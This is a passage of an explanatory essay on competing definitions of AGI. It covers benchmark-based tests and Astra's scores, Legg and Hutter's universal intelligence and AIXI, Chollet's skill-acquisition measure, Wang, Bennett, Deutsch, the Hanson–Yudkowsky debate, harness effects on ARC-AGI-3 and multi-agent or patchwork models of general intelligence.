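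The choice of mean doesn't affect the paper's definition of AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability scores 100% by every method. It does affect statements about how close a system is, such as the claim that GPT-5 was halfway there. The choice matters little for a threshold slightly below 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. A system can't score above 95% unless it gets more than half marks on every ability, so a system with amnesia would fall short.

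### Lists of hard tasks

Another approach is to test for accomplishments that would impress a sceptic, rather than for abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI* and a long-standing critic of language models, proposed five in 2022. A system should be able to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues replied that failing some of these tasks might rule a system out as AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough to qualify it. The cooking task also requires a robot, which most definitions of AGI do not.

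Marcus later drew up a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed that a system that managed eight of them would be strong evidence of the "G" in AGI. The tasks are very different so that no single trick is likely to work on eight. This approach requires far fewer assumptions about how minds work than a list of faculties does, and it allows for a couple of failures.

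It also sets a very high bar. Three of the ten tasks are to produce a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. A system that could do the other seven would still need one of these to pass. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consultancy Forrester in September 2026, argues that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That seems right, since hardly any human could pass. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an obvious candidate for the discovery, but a model other than Astra found it.

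### Astra against the tests

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests for AGI on 10 September 2026, a week after its launch. The list ran from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, to a test in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

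Astra's scores on current benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
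| AutomationBench | Automating work | 41.4% |

On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

Astra may be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work, but these percentages can't establish that, because the people who write a benchmark decide how hard it is. If AutomationBench had included more easy tasks, the same system would have scored higher. Judging whether 41.4% is good requires knowing how people do on the same tasks, which is why Burnell and colleagues insist on a human sample. ARC-AGI-3 has one, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. Yet the benchmark's makers warn against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

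The society also had to leave gaps because many of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. For the imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

Forrester reached a definite answer because it had its own criteria. In August 2025 it published a description of the first stage of AGI, which it called "competent", and 13 months later it decided that Astra narrowly met that description. Writing criteria down in advance is good practice because it stops people from changing them after seeing the result. But Forrester's competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. It has little in common with DeepMind's second level except the name, and a system that needed close supervision would fail OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy.

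### The argument that AGI arrived years ago

Some people think all these tests are late because AGI already exists. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, such as GPT-4, were already AGI. They considered generality the essential property, and those models could discuss almost any subject, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that it has to come with some level of performance, because a model that often gets mathematics wrong is not yet general enough in any useful sense.

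The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller version of the case in a Nature comment in early 2026. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they argue that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, resemble a human mind or surpass one. People misremember things and hold biased beliefs, so a machine's errors shouldn't disqualify it either.

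Chen and colleagues then assess language models by the kinds of evidence we accept for general intelligence in humans. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They judge that models have reached the first two tiers, and point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much less evidence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a human being clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

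The philosophers who commented at Daily Nous were mostly unpersuaded. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a definition in human terms, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin objected to using behaviour as the standard. In principle, a gigantic look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks we judge people not only by their words but also by our knowledge that they produce those words in roughly the way we do. We know that a machine does not, which is a reason to examine it more closely, just as someone who had heard that the shops were full of convincing wax fruit would have reason to examine an apple.

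Maudlin's example shows that a system can give good answers without being intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the threshold schemes, because Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system works. If a look-up table could design drugs and run companies, a government would need to worry about it as much as about an intelligent system that could do the same.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compares the AI of early 2026 with four prominent definitions of AGI and finds that it met none of them. It was superhuman at some things but worse than almost everyone at others, such as organising a bathroom renovation over several weeks, finding its way around a website or learning from long experience. Todd wrote this before Astra, so his list of failings is out of date in places, but his reason for setting the threshold at human level does not depend on it. An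 AI that can do less than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything they can would be more like a new supply of workers, including researchers who could build better AI. He therefore worries that saying "AGI is already here" will make people complacent, because they will see that not much has happened.

Todd agrees with Chen and colleagues about much of the evidence. They differ mainly over which humans to compare a model with. Chen and colleagues use one person, who knows a few things well and most things badly, while Todd uses the people an employer would hire for each job. Todd's standard makes sense for predicting what will happen to the economy, but it is an odd test of general intelligence because no individual would pass it.

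### Facts, words and vague destinations

If two people agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, more testing won't settle the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions that count task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a scale of capabilities, a psychometric profile, or how efficiently a system learns new skills (the AI researcher François Chollet's approach) did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might get different results.

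The more important claim is that these definitions measure different quantities. If one surveyor measures a house's height and another its floor area, better instruments won't make their numbers agree.

Aguilera Briones connects this with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Words such as "art" and "democracy" both describe a thing and praise it. They also cover several qualities that people weigh differently, so competent speakers can argue forever about how to apply them without anyone being confused. "Intelligence" is likewise a compliment that covers many qualities. New cases keep changing how people use it, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

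Another of Gallie's conditions is that everyone recognises a shared example of the concept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets it. It may not, because people disagree about even the obvious candidate, human beings. Chen and colleagues use humans as an example, but Alison Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence at all, and Ilya Sutskever says that a human being is not an AGI. AGI may therefore be even less settled than democracy, since people at least agree that some countries are democracies.

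Vagueness is a different and milder problem. People who agree on what baldness is can still disagree about whether a particular man is bald, because nobody has fixed the number of hairs. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for a drive. A driver in Utah knows which way to go and knows that they have not arrived. Closer in, the passengers can disagree about whether they are there yet, even with a map, because the region has no exact edge.

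"AGI" was a useful word for so long because nobody needed a pass mark while every system failed every version of the test, as was the case in 2005. The arguments have become worse as systems have improved, because the pass mark now matters. People also want different things from AGI. Some want a machine that can do most jobs, and others want one that learns like a child. They are like two travelers, one going to San Francisco and the other to San Jose, who can both say "the Bay Area" for most of the journey but need different exits near the end.

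Some of the disagreement is still about facts, and tests can settle that part. Forrester found that Astra did not retain what it learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games after the run ended. An employer could find out whether a system improves at a job over a month by trying it, and the answer would be useful whatever people called the system.

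## Is AGI an algorithm waiting to be discovered?

On the algorithm view, how a system learns or reasons matters more than the abilities a test can show. People who hold this view disagree about what the method is. Some have written it down as mathematics, and others think nobody has any idea yet how it works.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact version comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

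Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
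| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score, or "universal intelligence" |

An environment can be a game, a maze or a job. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from the observations and rewards to get a high score.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests already reward this. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

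Deep Blue would get a very low score despite its superb chess, because chess is a single environment, complicated enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. Their scale makes no reference to people, unlike tests that compare a machine with a sample of adults.

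### The ideal agent

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then works out the expected reward for every possible course of action across those environments. It takes the first step of the best plan, sees what happens, adjusts the weights and starts again.

No computer can run AIXI. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. Even if the lengths of the shortest programs were known, planning over every possible future would take far too long. AIXI is therefore closer to a specification than to an ordinary algorithm, because it defines what an ideal learner would do but gives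 an engineer no way to build one.

The universal intelligence measure can be approximated. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs that describe environments, running an agent in each, and weighting its results by the length of the program. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

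### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer with a fixed programming language. If that language had a built-in command for chess, the shortest description of a chess environment would be only a few bits long, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply.

A toy case shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets full reward in the first environment and none in the others, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three. On a different reference machine, the lengths are 3, 2 and 1, which reverses the weights.

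| Agent | Reward in the three environments | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins on the first machine and loses badly on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians can often ignore this problem when they use program length, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator added. Changing machines therefore changes the shortest length by at most the length of the translator, and a hundred-bit translator makes no practical difference for a string of a trillion digits. But the length is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a hundred bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30, and two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case.

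Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. In one case, the choice of machine gives a single environment nearly all the weight, and the agent's first action there decides everything. The action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward for ever, so AIXI scores close to 0. Any other action leads to full reward for ever, so agents that begin differently score close to 1. With another machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

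AIXI's behaviour can go wrong too, because its starting beliefs are weights of the same kind. If it begins almost certain that departing from some routine means zero reward for ever, it will keep to the routine as long as that brings reasonably high reward, and so will never find out that the belief was false.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they decided how much each of their ten abilities should count, although Legg and Hutter have infinitely many weights to justify. The result is a serious setback for the idea of one best method of learning, because how well a method does depends on what one assumes about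 the world.

### Learning a lot from a little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks instead of on an absolute scale. It is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over those tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Chollet does not accept skill alone as evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably.

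In outline, Chollet's formula for a single task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution differs from what the system could get from its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that worked in training. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet weights the result for each task by how much people value that task, then averages over all the tasks in the range.

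Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience worth 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 2 for the first learner (0.6 / 0.3) and 1 for the second (0.6 / 0.6). By this measure, the first learner is twice as intelligent at that task, although both would get the same mark on a test of skill.

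Chollet's formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and he has to assume a fixed reference machine. These problems are less serious for his proposal than for Legg and Hutter's, because he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. He wanted a definition that was useful for designing tests, and it led to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Aguilera Briones warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to that.

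Although Chollet puts great weight on how a system learns, he rejects the strongest form of the algorithm view. He thinks human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as human bodies can swim and climb mountains but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of towns, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest town next. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions but not in four. If human intelligence were universal, he writes, AI would be a riddle with one answer, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. He concludes instead that AI is not "a single one-time riddle to be solved". He had already argued in 2017 that much of human intelligence lies in civilisation and not in individual brains.

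### Wang and the value of limits

AGI researcher Pei Wang rejects AIXI as a model of intelligence because it has unlimited time and memory. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He requires an intelligent system to have finite hardware, deal with tasks that can arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and stay open to new information of any kind, including information that contradicts its beliefs. His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, defends these limits as the conditions that every real information system works under.

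Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of this definition and thought the mention of limits was either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They also argued that people don't judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

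The rat is a good argument about how to rank finished agents, but it is less persuasive as advice on finding the method, because limits on time and knowledge largely determine which methods work. Much of what people admire in a strong chess player is a sense of which moves to ignore, which a player with unlimited time would never need because they could examine every possible game. Wang's own program, NARS, has to reason with incomplete and uncertain knowledge and revise its conclusions as it goes.

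Under Wang's definition, a system could adapt well and still achieve very little. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts.

### Software and whatever runs it

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's share a deeper mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that software has no intelligence apart from the thing that interprets it. Descartes held that an immaterial mind steers the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the mind with software and the gland with a computer.

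In his account, software produces instructions, an interpreter turns them into behaviour, and the environment determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A thermostat program that sends a signal whenever a room gets cold works well if it is connected to a heater, but makes the room colder and colder if it is connected to an air conditioner. It is therefore meaningless to ask how good the program is without knowing what it is connected to. On this view, the trouble with the reference machine is one case of a general problem.

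Bennett instead treats body, software and surroundings as one system, which also avoids assuming where an agent ends and its environment begins. He replaces Occam's razor with a preference for the "weakest" rule, the one that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that, in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110–500% over choosing the simplest. Binary arithmetic is a very narrow domain, so this is only weak evidence about general intelligence.

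Bennett's objection has less force in everyday engineering, where people take great care to make hardware interchangeable. The same weights give nearly the same answers on different chips, so developers can usually compare two models without mentioning the chips. They can't ignore the harness as easily. Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, and anyone who quotes one of them as a fact about the model alone is making the mistake Bennett describes.

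Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no algorithm of the present kind could be a true agent. Living things build and maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own, while an algorithm gets its goals from people. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. But his conclusion depends partly on defining general intelligence to include the ability to set one's own goals. A machine that did most of the world's jobs with goals set by people would not be AGI by his definition but could be by OpenAI's.

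### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks that researchers have been looking in the wrong place, but he doesn't object to algorithms. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* for the magazine Aeon, he argued that the laws of physics imply that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. A reader quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that methods for reasoning with probabilities had been a very important advance.

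Deutsch's explanation was that programmers normally start by specifying what a program should do, and nobody knows how to specify the creation of new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at theories and then test them, rather than deriving them from evidence. On this view, a program that extracts patterns from data is doing the wrong thing, however well it does so. Deutsch gives the example of calendars, on which every year he had seen before 2000 began with "19". A machine that extended the pattern would have expected the year after 1999 to begin with "19" too, but Deutsch expected "20" because he understood how calendars work.

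According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch wrote in 2011 that once people understand how creativity works, programming AGI "will not be difficult". This is the purest form of the algorithm view, on which the only obstacle is one missing idea. He also said no test of behaviour could detect AGI, because an observer can't tell how much of a program's knowledge came from the people who made it.

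By 2026 it was harder to maintain that AI systems could not create knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, lists the Navier–Stokes proof, faster ways to multiply matrices and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the things AI systems had produced. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found it yet, so anyone who denies that the system created knowledge must also deny that solving a famous open problem counts as creating knowledge.

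Deutsch has since put more emphasis on where a thinker's aims come from. Replying to a test Sam Altman proposed for a future GPT-8, he said human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. People at OpenAI chose to work on Navier–Stokes, so he can consistently say the system was not a general intelligence. But choosing a problem is a different ability from solving it, and a large part of his original case was that programs could not create anything new.

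Deutsch's argument has also had a gap since 2012. Natural selection produced creative people even though no one understood creativity. Training could similarly produce a model that contains the method for creativity before anyone has discovered that method in the sense he meant.

### A few insights or a great deal of content

Even if general intelligence is a method, the method could be short or extremely long. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011. They cared mainly because of what it implied for takeoff, the period in which AI advances from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

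Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of a mind, mattered most, and that a few deep insights might be enough to build a mind. In support, he noted that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and that the two lines separated only several million years ago, which left little time for natural selection to produce many complicated new parts. If a fairly small change in design was enough to get humans to the Moon, a single team with the right insights might pull far ahead of everyone else.

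Hanson thought that capable minds depend mostly on content, a huge stock of facts, skills and small tools. He admired the emphasis on content in Cyc, a project in which people had been entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since 1984. He argued that big insights are rare in the history of technology and that most progress comes from many small improvements in many places. He credited much of the human lead over chimpanzees to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned. If so, a single team could not get far ahead, because it would need everyone else's content.

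In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind's program had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a simple design's success at it is weak evidence of how many tools a general intelligence would need.

That reply doesn't apply to the language models that have appeared since 2020, because they are not narrow. Developers built them with one main architecture, the transformer, and at first trained them mostly on one task, predicting the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with these models, told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well, a model has to learn some chemistry,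 which Cyc's staff would have had to type in. A basic program for training a small model of this type takes only a few hundred lines of code, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the simplicity of the design.

But the transformer design can do very little without training. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and almost everything they encoded came from text that people had written over centuries. This is much closer to Hanson's picture, in which ability comes from a large store of content that a whole culture has accumulated.

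The record of improvement since then also favours Hanson. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the last decade computation per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year through better hardware, spending on computation has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these factors give growth of about 11 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, or 58% on a higher estimate of their progress. But Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic gains largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer.

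This evidence concerns the path researchers have taken so far, and it can't rule out a better one. Genewein and colleagues treat new paradigms and further scaling as separate possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted the method that succeeded. In 2008 Yudkowsky was dismissive of neural networks, and Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before they learned to build a mind from scratch. The successful method used a simple architecture to absorb a large amount of content, whereas the two men had argued as though these were competing approaches.

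### Bach's complaint about data

Joscha Bach objects to this method because current systems have to read far too much. He told Musser in September 2026 that they also use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. Bennett made a similar complaint in 2025. He accepted that scaling would eventually work, but added that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He also predicted that models such as GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty, because novel things by definition have few examples.

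Chollet gives a reason to doubt the common reply that evolution has already given people an enormous amount of training. Evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. Most of what people know at birth is therefore basic knowledge of objects, numbers, space and other agents, which they share with other primates. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's weights take up several hundred. Human beings therefore show that a way of learning with less training exists, and in that sense there is still an algorithm to discover.

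Current systems may still be AGI, because a wasteful method can produce a capable machine, and most people who want one would accept the waste if they could afford it. Astra used few actions in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This also counts against Bennett's prediction, since it suggests that a model can learn a new game quickly even if training it took an immense amount of text. Bennett could answer that newer models combine learning with other techniques.

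Whether Astra is an efficient learner by Chollet's standard depends on what counts as the learner. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is the procedure that trains a network to play games, and the trained network is only a "skill program", the procedure's fixed output. If Astra is also a skill program, the candidate for AGI is OpenAI's training process, which learns very slowly. If the learner is Astra itself, what it read in training counts as prior knowledge, and only the part relevant to the new game lowers its score.

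## What counts as one AGI: a model, a system built around it, or many agents together?

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on what counts as the learner. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step of the test's games, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player has to find out by experiment what the squares represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

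About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Most people would score well below that, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

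### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. Astra did far better with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for two later models.

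| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness made much more difference than the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works on a problem before answering. The original Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but did not get above 62.7% with the standard harness, even at maximum effort.

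OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

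Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The figure is somewhat inflated because they reran the games that went badly, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Still, the scores of 13%, 38% and 95% all came from Sol with the same weights.

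The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. Wu (2026) argues more carefully in a Chinese commentary, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, that 62.7% is closer to the model's ability, while 99.9% measures a complete, optimised system. But both scores are for a model plus some software, because a language model can't press a button in a game without a harness. The standard software used for the lower score has a poor memory, so that score partly reflects the software as well as the model.

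The adapter is a harness that adds no knowledge of the games and only preserves what the model has produced, so the model deserves most of the credit for the 99.9%. Zeng and colleagues' harness supplies a method of investigation that the model might not have followed by itself, so the harness's designers deserve more of the credit.

The credit is harder to divide when a model builds some of the software itself. In another ARC Prize set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it made its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that modelled how patrols moved. No person wrote those programs, but they are not part of Astra's weights. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

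ARC Prize now publishes both scores for each model. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter is closer to what customers use, since ChatGPT also retains reasoning and condenses long records. If 90% were the pass mark for AGI, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass with the adapter and clearly fail with the standard harness.

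### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A company can also run many copies of a model at once. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. AGI Society pointed out that Astra did not produce the proof, but it isn't clear that the stronger internal model should get the credit either.

If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. How much a single agent could do depends on how the agents worked together. Suppose each agent worked independently and had one chance in 5,000 of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. Any successful agent would have found the proof without help from the others, so the group would have done nothing that a single lucky agent could not do.

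Suppose instead that some agents proved small results, others built on them, and others ruled out dead ends. Suppose also that no agent ever saw the whole argument, and that a single copy would have lost track of it however long it ran. The ability would then belong to the group, just as an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner although none of its engineers could build one alone. The number of agents and the number of hours could be the same in both cases.

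OpenAI arguably deserves credit too, since its staff chose the problem and provided the computing power. Some of the credit may even belong to people outside the company. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The right unit depends on why someone is asking. A government that wants to know what OpenAI can do should look at the whole company, including its unreleased models and data centres. A customer should look at the product, and an Astra subscription in September did not include 10,000 agents running a stronger model. So if AGI is a product, the proof is poor evidence that anyone had released one, though it is strong evidence of what OpenAI had in-house.

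### AI services and the patchwork hypothesis

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people should picture advanced AI as many separate services rather than one machine with one mind. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), Drexler claimed that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating such services than from a single agent.

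The services are "comprehensive" because one of them can develop a new service when a customer needs something that no existing service can do. The system can therefore be general even though each service is narrow, and no service needs a goal beyond finishing its current job.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to the arrival of AGI. Under their patchwork hypothesis, general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, a network produces a financial report, although no agent in it can do financial analysis alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

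They expect economic incentives to favour this outcome. The best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The software around an agent also tends to make it better at one kind of work and sometimes worse at others. Shared communication protocols then let specialised agents find one another and pass on tasks. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it becomes almost free, the network could gain abilities very suddenly, for example when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks to agents. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and people might not recognise it at once.

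The example is weaker than it looks because agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues also based their argument on the limits of individual agents in 2025, when most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have improved greatly since then, and Brockman's stated aim of "one AGI, one system" is close to the opposite of a patchwork. The Navier–Stokes agents are not a clear example of a patchwork either, because they apparently all used the same model and so had much the same skills. The argument from cost has held up better, since a model that can do everything may still be an expensive choice for a simple task such as sorting invoices.

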